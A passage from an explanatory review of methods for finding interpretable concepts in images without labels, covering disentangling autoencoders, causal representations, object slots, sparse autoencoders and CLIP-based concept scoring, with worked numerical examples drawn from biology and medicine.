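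Researchers can also label only part of the data, or ask only for the labels that matter most. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) extracts concepts from partly labelled datasets to avoid labelling every training image, as bottleneck models require. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) saves effort at prediction time by using a policy to choose which concepts to ask a person about. In its chest X-ray task, anyone can recognise a fracture or a medical device, but an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician, and some findings take a radiologist. A good policy could therefore reserve radiologists for the questions that only they can answer. In the knee experiment, two corrections out of ten removed about a quarter of the error, which suggests that a few well-chosen answers can improve predictions considerably.

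Some newer methods avoid concept labels, either by taking names from language models or by choosing from a pool of concepts found without supervision, as *AnyBottle* (2026) does. Software is moving in the same direction. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a library for explaining language models, offers 15 ways to learn concepts from unlabelled activations and leaves concepts specified in advance for a later version. But researchers still need some human labels to measure how often the resulting scores are wrong.

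These savings help less with rare concepts. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded 18 signs in knees, but Koh and colleagues left out eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images and the models could not learn them well. A biologist would face the same shortage of examples with an unusual fin injury, and a pattern that nobody has noticed yet has no name to use as a label.

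## The case for finding concepts in unlabelled data

In the unsupervised route, a program finds candidate concepts in unlabelled data, and people decide afterwards what they are. This could show a biologist that the dolphins she studies differ in a way that no field guide mentions.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) suggest in *Representation Learning* that people named categories because the things they perceive already fall into clusters, which brains discovered and cultures passed on. If so, a program that looks for the same clusters in unlabelled data should find many concepts that people have already named, and perhaps others that they missed.

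The program also needs some assumption about what to look for, as the ring of four pixels shows. Suppose it sees the six possible images, without Y, and doesn't know how the pixels are arranged. Swapping the numbers of pixels 2 and 3 would leave the set of six images the same but change which two images show opposite pixels, so the program can't identify adjacency from the images alone. Now suppose the images are frames of films in which both bright pixels move one place round the ring at every step. Adjacent pairs then stay adjacent, and opposite pairs stay opposite. Adjacency is the only property that stays constant within each film but differs between films, so the program can find it without labels if we assume that the interesting properties are the ones that last.

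### Assumptions that can replace labels

Bengio and colleagues list ten such assumptions, or priors, that they expect to help with many tasks.

| Prior | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | Similar inputs have similar outputs |
| Multiple factors | Several underlying factors produce the data, and what one learns about one factor holds for many settings of the others |
| Hierarchy | Abstract concepts consist of simpler ones |
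| Semi-supervised learning | Factors that explain the inputs also help to explain the target |
| Shared factors | Different prediction tasks depend on some of the same factors |
| Manifolds | Realistic inputs occupy a small, thin part of the space of possible inputs |
| Natural clustering | Examples of different categories lie apart, with little in between |
| Coherence in time and space | Successive or neighbouring observations usually share the same concepts |
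| Sparsity | Only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input |
| Simple dependencies | High-level factors relate to each other in simple, often linear, ways |

Most unsupervised methods turn one or two of these assumptions into a mathematical penalty or constraint, but no assumption holds for every concept. Dolphins' ages don't fall into clusters, for example, so a method that relies on clustering will divide them at arbitrary points.

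### Separating the factors behind an image

Suppose that a few independent factors, such as a dolphin's position, its size and the light, produce every photograph. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, try to recover such factors with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent variables z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. The encoder gives only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximises, averaged over the images,

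E[ log p(x | z) ] − β × KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so it rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this image and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, in which the latent variables are independent and each follows a standard normal curve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the reference. Each latent variable contributes

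½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty but gives the decoder no information. If it instead has μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for a particular photograph, it adds a penalty of about 2.3, which is then multiplied by β. At β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE. At β = 5, the same latent variable has to raise the log probability of the image by more than 11.6 to be worth using. Higgins and colleagues used values of β from 5, for pictures of chairs, to 250, for photographs of celebrities.

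*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with pictures of a single blurred spot that differ only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, and small changes in a variable sometimes made the spot jump. With β = 150, the model used two variables and the spot moved smoothly.

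They explain the separation by how much each factor helps the decoder reconstruct the image. In pictures of simple white shapes, an error of a few pixels in position ruins the match, so the model gains most by encoding position first. To check this, they gave a simplified model the true factors and gradually raised the limit on how much information it could use, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the position, at 7.3 also the size, at 15.4 the shape, and at 23.8 the rotation. Because the factors need different levels of precision, and the encoder can only set precision separately for each latent variable, the model does better by keeping each factor in its own variable.

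The same reasoning suggests that the model could miss small details that matter to scientists, such as a notch in a fin, because it uses its limited capacity to encode features that change many pixels. Higgins and colleagues themselves point out that a high β loses fine detail.

### Independence as a guide

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, take the penalty apart. Averaged over all images, the divergence is the sum of three quantities:

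- the information that z carries about which image it came from
- the total correlation, which is zero only if the latent variables are independent of each other across the dataset
- the distance of each single latent variable from its standard normal curve

Their version, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation by β, so raising β encourages independence without also increasing the penalty on information about the image. The spot shows why independence can pick out sensible axes. If the spot is equally likely to be anywhere in a square, its horizontal and vertical positions are independent, but its positions along the two diagonals are not, because a spot at the far end of one diagonal is in a corner and must be at the middle of the other. A penalty on total correlation therefore favours the horizontal and vertical axes.

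To compare methods, Chen and colleagues find the two latent variables that carry the most information about each true factor, then measure the gap between the two amounts. A large gap means that mainly one variable represents the factor. On artificial shapes and faces, β-TCVAE achieved both a larger gap and a better model of the images than β-VAE.

The best evidence in this work that the unsupervised route can go beyond existing labels comes from images of chairs. Higgins and colleagues compared β-VAE with a method that learned from partial labels. Both methods found the angle of view, but β-VAE also found the width of the chair and the style of its legs. The other method could not learn these because nobody had labelled them.

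A researcher can see what a latent variable stands for by encoding an image, moving that variable from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looking at the decoded images. The same method can change one concept in an image, which a concept detector cannot do. For example, a biologist whose model had a latent variable for fin length could generate the same dolphin with a shorter fin, although the image would be blurred.

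Such a picture is useful only to the extent that the method separates one concept from another. In the photographs of celebrities, one latent variable ran from an elderly man to a younger woman. This variable may describe well how the photographs vary, but it mixes age with sex, so a scientist could not use it to study either one separately. The method also involves human judgement, because researchers choose β using a few labels or by checking whether the pictures make sense.

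Some factors do not fit the standard penalty. Yang (2022), in *unsupervised machine learning for physical concepts*, considers a ball that moves round a circle. A physicist would describe its position by one number, the angle, but the angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 while the ball hardly moves, and a network can't easily learn such a jump. The two ordinary coordinates are continuous but depend on each other, since x² + y² is constant, so the penalty discourages them. Yang first counts the holes in the shape that the data form, and then adds a term such as |x² + y² − 1| to the training objective. The scientist supplies some knowledge of the concepts' geometry instead of a list of concepts. Biologists will meet the same problem, because animals and cells photographed from above can point in any direction.

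### Looking for causes that change separately

Factors in the world are often dependent. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of forks and knives, which tend to appear together although we want to represent them separately. They propose looking for causal variables S1, …, Sn that may influence each other and that produce the image X through some unknown function G, so that X = G(S1, …, Sn). In their account, the mechanisms, or rules by which each variable depends on its causes, are independent, meaning that changing one leaves the others unchanged and knowing one gives no information about the others.

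They illustrate this with weather stations, where altitude affects temperature. In a made-up example, half the stations in one country and four-fifths in another are high up. In both countries, 90% of high stations and 30% of low ones are cold, because the physics is the same.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| P(high) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(cold given high) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(cold given low) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
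| P(cold) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| P(high given cold) | 0.75 | 0.92 |

If we describe the stations in the causal direction, by altitude and then by temperature given altitude, we have to revise only the first row for the second country, whereas starting from temperature means revising everything. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, according to which a small change in the data usually affects only a few mechanisms if the description uses the causal variables. Pushing a cube off its support with a finger changes two positions but many pixels, and moving the camera may change every pixel.

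A program can use the hypothesis in place of labels. It compares images from before and after a change, or from different places, and favours latent variables of which only a few differ between the images. In a biologist's terms, two photographs of one dolphin taken a second apart differ in the animal's angle and the waterline but show the same notches. Photographs of it from successive years may differ by just one new notch.

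Finding concepts without labels places demands on the data. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that infinitely many sets of variables fit equally well if all the images come from one unchanging distribution, and that which factors a program can separate depends on which changes it sees. If nobody photographed any animal both before and after an injury, the program may fail to separate notches from the animal's identity. A biologist who labels fewer images may therefore need to make more repeated observations. Schölkopf and colleagues present a research programme more than a finished tool, and say that good algorithms are often missing even for the cases that researchers understand.

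### Splitting a scene into objects

Schölkopf and colleagues treat object discovery as a special case of the same idea, since moving one object usually leaves the rest in place. The standard method, from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), represents a scene as a handful of vectors called slots, each of which should end up describing one object or the background.

*Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) gives the central step as a formula. A network first turns the image into features, one for each small region. The program starts with K random slots and computes a matching score M_ij between each feature i and each slot j. It then divides each feature among the slots:

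A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_k exp(M_ik)

The shares of each feature add up to 1, so a slot can take more of a region only if the other slots get less of it. If a patch of a dolphin's back scores 2 with the first slot and 0 with the second, the first gets 88% of it and the second 12%. The program then moves each slot towards the average of the features, weighted by the slot's shares, and repeats the two steps several times. During training, a decoder has to rebuild the whole image from the slots, which works best if each slot describes something compact and self-contained.

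This suffices for simple scenes, but according to *FORLA* (2025), training on unlabelled images alone works poorly on complex real photographs. Recent methods therefore start from the features of a large pretrained network and rebuild those instead of the pixels. The models in *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) use DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, and produce a mask for each slot showing which patches belong to that slot. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) lists several methods used on video that also build on pretrained features.

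Slots separate objects without sorting them into kinds. The same slot may hold a dolphin in one photograph and a boat in the next, so a biologist still needs some way to recognise the dolphins. If there are too many slots, several may settle on one object. *When Slots Compete* (2026) deals with this by merging slots whose attention maps overlap. Schölkopf and colleagues note that one can represent an object as a single unit or as a combination of parts, so there is no general answer to whether the "object" is the dolphin or its fin. Slots would be more useful for counting dolphins than for measuring the notches in their fins.

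### A formula for dividing cells

In *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, Soelistyo and Lowe went from pixels to a scientific statement. They asked what distinguishes a cell in interphase, the long stage between divisions, from one in metaphase, when the chromosomes line up before the cell divides. The question is a good test because biologists know the answer. Chromatin, the material of the chromosomes, is spread through the nucleus in interphase and packed along a line in metaphase.

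They first trained a β-TCVAE on about 2.1 million small, unlabelled microscope images of dog kidney cells. Four of its 32 latent variables described the central cell: z3 and z29 varied with the size of its chromatin, and z17 and z21 with how elongated it was. The rest described other features, such as the neighbouring cells. Next, they trained classifiers on the latent variables, using 8,021 images with known stages, and pruned some of the classifiers until each had only a few connections left. All ten of these sparse classifiers kept exactly the four variables for the central cell. Finally, they used a symbolic regression program, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, to search for a short expression in those four variables.

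| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Size of its formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from an ordinary network | Dense network | 9,697 | 99.7% |
| β-TCVAE variables | Dense network | 8,641 | 99.0% |
| β-TCVAE variables | Sparse network | 180 | 97.0% |
| β-TCVAE variables | Symbolic formula | 17 | 97.4% |

The formula that they chose as the best balance between accuracy and simplicity classifies a cell as being in metaphase if

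z29 × (z17² + z21²) − e^(e^z3)

is zero or more. Take a cell with z29 = 1, z17 = 2, z21 = 0 and z3 = 0. The result is 4 − 2.72 = 1.28, so the cell is in metaphase. If its chromatin were perfectly round, z17 and z21 would both be 0 and the result would be −2.72, which means interphase. If z3 were 1, the last term would grow to 15.15 and the answer would again be interphase. The two variables for elongation enter only through the sum of their squares, so the result doesn't depend on which way the cell points. This looks like Yang's circle again, where a direction takes two numbers, and here the formula combined them correctly without help.

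Soelistyo and Lowe emphasise that the formula keeps 98% of the dense classifier's accuracy, but it misclassifies 2.6% of test images, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary network. Some of the lost accuracy, however, came from a shortcut. The dense classifier on the β-TCVAE variables had learned that dividing cells have fewer close neighbours. This association may be real, but a cell's stage is a property of that cell alone. The shortcut was easy to expose because the variables were separated, so Soelistyo and Lowe could reverse the classifier's decisions by altering only the latent variables for the background.

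The study also shows how easily a name can mislead. Soelistyo and Lowe conclude from the formula that metaphase cells tend to be smaller than interphase cells, but in explaining the shortcut they write that metaphase cells tend to be larger. The images show only chromatin, so both statements can be true if "size" in the first means the area of the chromatin. A reader who took it to mean the size of the whole cell would learn something false. The test problem was also simple, as Soelistyo and Lowe acknowledge, with two classes that a trained eye can tell apart. The study shows that the steps can work together, but not whether they would find an answer that nobody knew.

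### Taking apart a network that already exists

A scientist who already has a well-trained network can look for concepts in its activations instead of training a new model. Put the activations for n images, or n patches of images, into a table A with one row for each. The aim is to write this table approximately as a product,

A ≈ ZD

where each row of D is a direction in activation space and each row of Z, the code, states how much of every direction one image contains. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main methods all minimise the same squared error, ‖A − ZD‖², and differ only in what they allow Z and D to be.

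The difference is easy to see in a network layer with two units and three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an image has the activation (1.2, 1.6) and the directions are given, although in practice a program learns them too.

Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) amounts to clustering, because it allows each row of Z only a single 1, with zeros elsewhere. It cuts the images of one class into segments of several sizes, runs them through the network and groups those with similar activations. The centre of each group is a concept. Every segment gets exactly one concept, so a striped fin can't count as both striped and a fin. In the example, the nearest direction is (0.6, 0.8), so ACE would describe the image by that direction alone and miss half of the activation.

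CRAFT, a later method, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. The entries of Z and D can be zero or any positive number, so an image can contain several concepts in different amounts, and one concept can never cancel another. This favours directions that stand for parts, which add up to a whole. In the example, CRAFT could code the activation exactly as 2 times the third direction, as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or as a blend of the two, and non-negativity alone doesn't favour any of them.

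Principal component analysis, an older technique, instead requires the directions to be at right angles and allows negative amounts. It rebuilds activations most accurately for a given number of directions. But because it picks out what varies, it may overlook the head of a dog if every picture of a dog shows one, as Fel and colleagues observe. They compared the three methods on the last layer of a standard image network, for ten classes of photographs. The relative error was 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for clustering. The share of zeros in the codes was 0%, 44% and 95% respectively. Non-negative factorisation was thus nearly as accurate as principal components, and its codes are easier for a person to read. It also found similar concepts in different samples of the images, which principal components did not.

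### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more concepts than it has units, no method that assigns one concept to each unit, or to each of a set of perpendicular axes, can find them all. Many researchers think layers normally hold more concepts than units. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each concept as a direction, with many more directions than units, nearly at right angles to each other, and only a few in use for any one input. A sparse autoencoder looks for a dictionary of these directions. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) relates sparse autoencoders to sparse coding, a technique from the 1990s, and points out that most versions assume activations are a linear function of the concepts.

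Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the usual form. With a as the activation, written as a row, the encoder computes the code and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

z = σ(aW + b_enc)

â = zD + b_dec

Here σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, W holds the weights of the encoder, and the two b's are constants that training adjusts. The program minimises

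‖a − â‖² + λ × R(z) + an auxiliary term

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalises codes with many non-zero entries or large ones, and is often the sum of the entries. The auxiliary term keeps directions from becoming completely unused.

Among the exact codes in the example, this penalty selects the one that uses only the third direction. The penalty is 2 for that code, 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 for the code that uses the first two directions, and somewhere in between for any blend. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly the concept is present. With λ = 0.4, the sum of error and penalty is smallest when the code is 1.8, not 2.

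TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest entries. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, giving scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If all three stayed, the decoder would produce (2.4, 3.2), twice the true activation. With K = 1, only the 2.0 remains, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so an image of a crowded scene can use more entries than one of an empty sea.

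Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, address the choice of dictionary size. A small dictionary may have one direction for "fin", while a large one may split it into many special cases and lose the general concept. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild the activation several times over, for example from the first 1,000 directions alone, from the first 4,000 and from all 16,000, and training adds up the errors:

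Σ_m ‖a − (z_1…m D_1…m + b_dec)‖²

where m runs over the chosen sizes. The early directions have to serve on their own, which encourages them to be general, and the later ones can add detail.

Sparsity is an assumption about the world, and it can mislead when concepts tend to occur together. Suppose that the first direction in the example stands for "wet", the second for "shiny", and wet things are usually shiny. The autoencoder will reduce the sparsity penalty by adding a third direction for "wet and shiny" and leaving the other two at zero for images that show both. A biologist who averaged outcomes over images with a high score for "wet" would then miss most of the wet animals.

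### What a large dictionary contains

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They learned 32,000 directions from the activations of a 768-unit layer on 1.4 million photographs. Each photograph gives 261 activations, most of them for small patches, and each activation may use 8 directions. Together, the directions accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Ordinary sparse autoencoders give different directions from one run to the next. To make the result more reproducible, the researchers required every direction to be an average of real activations.

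Some of the directions would hardly occur to anyone drawing up a list of labels. When a classifier on top of DINOv2 recognises an object, it relies partly on directions that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in the picture except on the object. To estimate depth, the network uses three families of directions that correspond to visual cues known from neuroscience. This supports the claim that unlabelled data can reveal things people had not thought to name, at least about the network. It leaves open whether the directions tell a scientist anything about rabbits or dolphins.

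Fel and colleagues also found that the angles between directions are further from 90 degrees than the hypothesis predicts and that the activations are partly dense. They suspect that a concept is often a region around a typical example, such as a typical rabbit among animals, rather than a direction that extends without limit. If they are right, a sparse autoencoder usefully approximates DINOv2's concepts but does not identify their boundaries.

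Concepts also have parts, as the prior about hierarchy assumes. Benou and Riklin Raviv train one autoencoder on activations for patches and another on activations for the whole image, then learn a sparse table of links between the two. They tested the links on photographs with outlined parts, where the correct table contains entries such as "a bird has wings". They used the labels to pick the best-matching direction for each animal, object and part, then recovered the correct links with an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for counting which directions occur together. With the TopK version, the scores were closer, at 0.75 and 0.70.

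*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* shows that a concept bottleneck model with a linear concept layer, like a sparse autoencoder, learns a set of directions and describes each image by non-negative amounts of them. The bottleneck model learns its directions from labels, whereas unsupervised methods find theirs through a constraint such as sparsity. The paper therefore proposes using the labelled directions as a partial check on the unsupervised ones. If a few of a sparse autoencoder's directions can be added together to give the labelled direction for "wing", the autoencoder has probably found some real structure, and its unnamed directions are worth examining more closely.

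### Reading a discovered feature

A direction found in unlabelled data is a list of numbers without a name. Researchers find out what it responds to by sorting images or patches by their score for that direction and looking at those with the highest scores. Fel and colleagues (2023) did this with small crops, and grouped the images of each class by the concepts that matter most to the network's decision. For "espresso", the groups include foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. For "zucchini", they include the plant in a vegetable garden, the flower, slices, and the spotted pattern of the skin. Nobody had supplied these concepts, but most people can describe them as soon as they see the crops.

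The highest-scoring patches show only part of what a direction responds to. A direction whose top twenty patches are all dolphin fins may respond more weakly to sails and cats' ears, so it helps to look at patches with middling scores too. Highlighted patches can also mislead. An "Elsewhere" direction highlights grass in one picture and sky in another, and someone who looks only at those patches may never guess that what they share is the absence of the rabbit.

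A biologist who thinks she understands a direction can test this by writing down a definition, such as "a pale crescent behind the fin", and using it to label new photographs without seeing their scores. She then compares her labels with the scores. If they agree, she has a new concept that colleagues can learn to recognise and a detector whose errors they can measure. She needs labels for only this one concept, and only after the program has found the direction.

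A first look at every direction in a dictionary of 32,000 would take more than 500 hours at one minute each, so somebody has to choose which directions to look at or find a faster way to name them.

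## The case for taking concept names from text and language models

Captions and language models may offer a faster way to name concepts. People have described vast numbers of photographs in words, and language models can list the features by which people recognise a bird or a building. If a program could match those words to images, a biologist could type "notched dorsal fin" and get a score for how well each photograph in her archive matches. She would not need labelled photographs or months to look through unnamed directions.

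### How a phrase becomes a concept score

Most of this work relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI with two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, so images and phrases are points in one space. Training adjusts both encoders until each image lies close to its own caption and far from the captions of other images. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the score of a phrase T for an image I as

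S(I, T) = ⟨M_img(I), M_text(T)⟩

where M_img and M_text are the two encoders. If both embeddings have length 1, this product is the cosine of the angle between them. In a space with two dimensions, a photograph at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 for "dorsal fin" at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for "bicycle" at (0.8, −0.6).

Real scores are much closer together. In the tests by Kazmierczak and colleagues, the averages lay between about 0.13 and 0.19. The scores rank images, but a score of 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance that the concept is present, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, puts recordings and captions in one space in the same way, so a researcher can score a recording for "a dog barking".

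### Concept lists from a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP scores in place of human labels to build a concept bottleneck model. They ask GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name or to each other, and phrases for which no training image gets a high CLIP score.

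They then compute the CLIP score of every remaining phrase for every training image. This gives a table P with one row per image and one column per phrase. Next, they take the activations f(x) of an existing network, which need not be CLIP, and learn a table of weights W so that each entry of Wf(x) rises and falls with one column of P. If p is the column for a phrase and q is the list of the corresponding entries over all images, both shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximises

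sim(p, q) = (p³ · q³) / (‖p³‖ ‖q³‖)

where the cube applies to each number separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27 and an image one standard deviation above enters as 1, so the images that match a phrase best count most. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any phrase whose similarity on new images stays below 0.45. Finally, they fit a linear classifier that uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

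| Images | Concepts | Label-free bottleneck | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 128 | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 824 | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| Birds (200 species) | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 2,202 | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4,505 | 72.0% | 76.1% |

This model used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues, but none of their attribute labels. It still classified the birds more accurately than a post-hoc bottleneck that used the expert-provided concepts and reached 59.6%. Each training run took about 20 hours or less.

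Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying network, which had already learned the 200 species from labels. The accuracy shows that scores for a few hundred phrases are enough to reproduce most of that network's decisions, but not that each score measures what its phrase describes. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that even randomly chosen directions can do nearly as well when there are enough of them.

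### Names for directions found without labels

A language model that proposes concepts in advance may propose some that the network can't detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore reverse the order. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of a large collection of web images and only then look for names. Because the autoencoder rebuilds CLIP embeddings, each of its directions d lies in the same space as the phrases, and its name is the closest word in a vocabulary V:

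name(d) = the word v in V with the largest cos(d, M_text(v))

The vocabulary is the 20,000 most frequent English words. The names include "turquoise" and "sunglasses", but also "asleep", for images of sleeping animals of different species. In a user study, people judged the images for these directions to be more consistent, and the names more accurate, than those for single CLIP units. Both approaches did worse where the nearest word was further away, so a researcher can use the cosine to help decide which names to distrust.

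Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names were good enough to guide changes to a classifier. They trained a classifier on photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, then tested it on birds in both settings. It correctly classified only 57.5% of waterbirds on land. When they kept only the concepts with names related to birds, this rose to 71.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. Someone could therefore have removed much of the background's influence by reading only the names.

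A single word gives little information about a direction, so Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use descriptions instead. They take the images that score highest on each direction and have a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, describe the visible features that help to identify each image. A language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates them, giving high ratings only to concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and don't describe the background. A program then selects phrases one at a time from the candidates that pass, always adding the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings.

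Gong and colleagues also replace the cosine score. They write each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few phrase embeddings and use the weights as concept scores. Suppose the embedding of "fin" is (1, 0), and those of "flipper" and an image are both (0.8, 0.6). The cosines are 0.8 for "fin" and 1 for "flipper", but "fin" may score well only because the phrases are similar. In the weighted sum, "flipper" has a weight of 1 and "fin" has a weight of 0. This is better if the image shows only a flipper, but wrong if it shows both.

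Across 11 sets of images, from flowers to satellite pictures, the resulting bottleneck averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the full embeddings. In three of these sets, accuracy hardly improved beyond about 300 concepts. Some of the explanations are odd, however. The most important concept for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", although the breed has no stripes.

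### Using a multimodal model to label the images

*Discover-then-Name* and *Concepts from Representations* both depend on CLIP's embeddings, but the method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) can start from any trained image network. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. To name a direction, they show GPT-4.1, a multimodal model, ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it. Five of the images that don't activate it closely resemble those that do, which pushes the model towards a more specific name.

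De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis about the direction. Instead of using the autoencoder's scores, they have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, then train a new detector on those labels. The procedure therefore ends like the labelled route, but with GPT-4.1 in place of human annotators. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or about $44 for the birds, which had 278 concepts and nearly 280,000 labels. Per label, this is about a sixteenth of what Jia and colleagues paid people.

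To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts a decision can depend on. They count the fewest concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score, and tune each model until the average is five. They compare against a version of VLG-CBM, in which a language model proposes the concepts and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases, marks them in the images.

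| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic bottleneck | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The mechanistic bottleneck used 73 concepts for the skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. It led *Discover-then-Name* on birds and skin partly because *Discover-then-Name* used general-purpose CLIP embeddings, while the other models used networks trained on those images. The comparison with the label-free bottleneck is more informative because both used the same network. Concepts taken from that network supported short explanations better than concepts generated by a language model.

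The mechanistic detectors separated new bird photographs that GPT-4.1 had marked as having a concept from those it had marked as lacking it, with an average AUC of 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.) De Santis and colleagues point out that these labels are not ground truth. A high AUC shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn, but GPT-4.1 may still be making consistent mistakes.

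### Scoring clinical terms

This approach suits medicine because medical journals and textbooks contain many captioned images. MONET, a version of CLIP for dermatology trained on 105,550 image-text pairs, scores pictures of skin for terms that a physician would use in a diagnosis, such as "ulcer" or "asymmetrical". *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2024) reports that board-certified dermatologists verified MONET's annotations and that it performed comparably to models trained on small sets of human concept labels.

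An audit using MONET covered a collection of more than 70,000 skin images that is often used to train diagnostic models. It found that lesions photographed with an orange sticker were mostly benign, possibly because dermatologists often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be harmless. An auditor who knows this can check whether a diagnostic model relies on the sticker. The audit didn't require labelling the images for stickers first, but someone had to think of the phrase "orange sticker" or include it in a list.

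Newer models follow the same pattern. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes DermLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder trained on biomedical literature. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes candidate concepts from a language model and scores them with CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It then splits each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. This is convenient but risky because it produces both a "present" and an "absent" group even if every image shows the concept or none does.

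### Scores that follow the context

Captions seldom list every part of an animal, so a model trained on them may learn to associate "beak" with birds without learning to detect beaks. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on building styles, birds and ImageNet classes. They used three groups of images: a class that normally has a certain part, with the part visible; the same class with the part out of view; and another class that never has the part.

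| Images | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.167 |
| Birds | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.127 |
| ImageNet | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.148 |

The scores distinguish the classes well but barely change with the presence of the part. The group without the part had the higher average in 40% to 50% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The test is somewhat biased against the scores, because images that lack a part are often close-ups, which tend to score higher. But a biologist who sorted her photographs by their CLIP score for "dorsal fin" could easily end up sorting them by "dolphin" instead. Her estimate of E[Y | C] would then describe dolphins in general, even though C is named "dorsal fin".

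Collecting more images doesn't cure this kind of error. Suppose that a labelling program flips a quarter of its labels for "boat" at random. The average label is then 0.75 for images with a boat and 0.25 for images without one, so a detector trained on enough of them still ranks the images correctly. If the program instead marks "boat" wherever there is water, the detector learns to respond to water. Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition for a faithful detector as

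E[ (c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x) ] = 0

where c̃ is the machine's label, c* the true one and f(x) the network's activations. The labels may contain errors, provided that the errors are unrelated to anything the network represents. Checking this takes some true labels.

### Filters, specialist models and image regions

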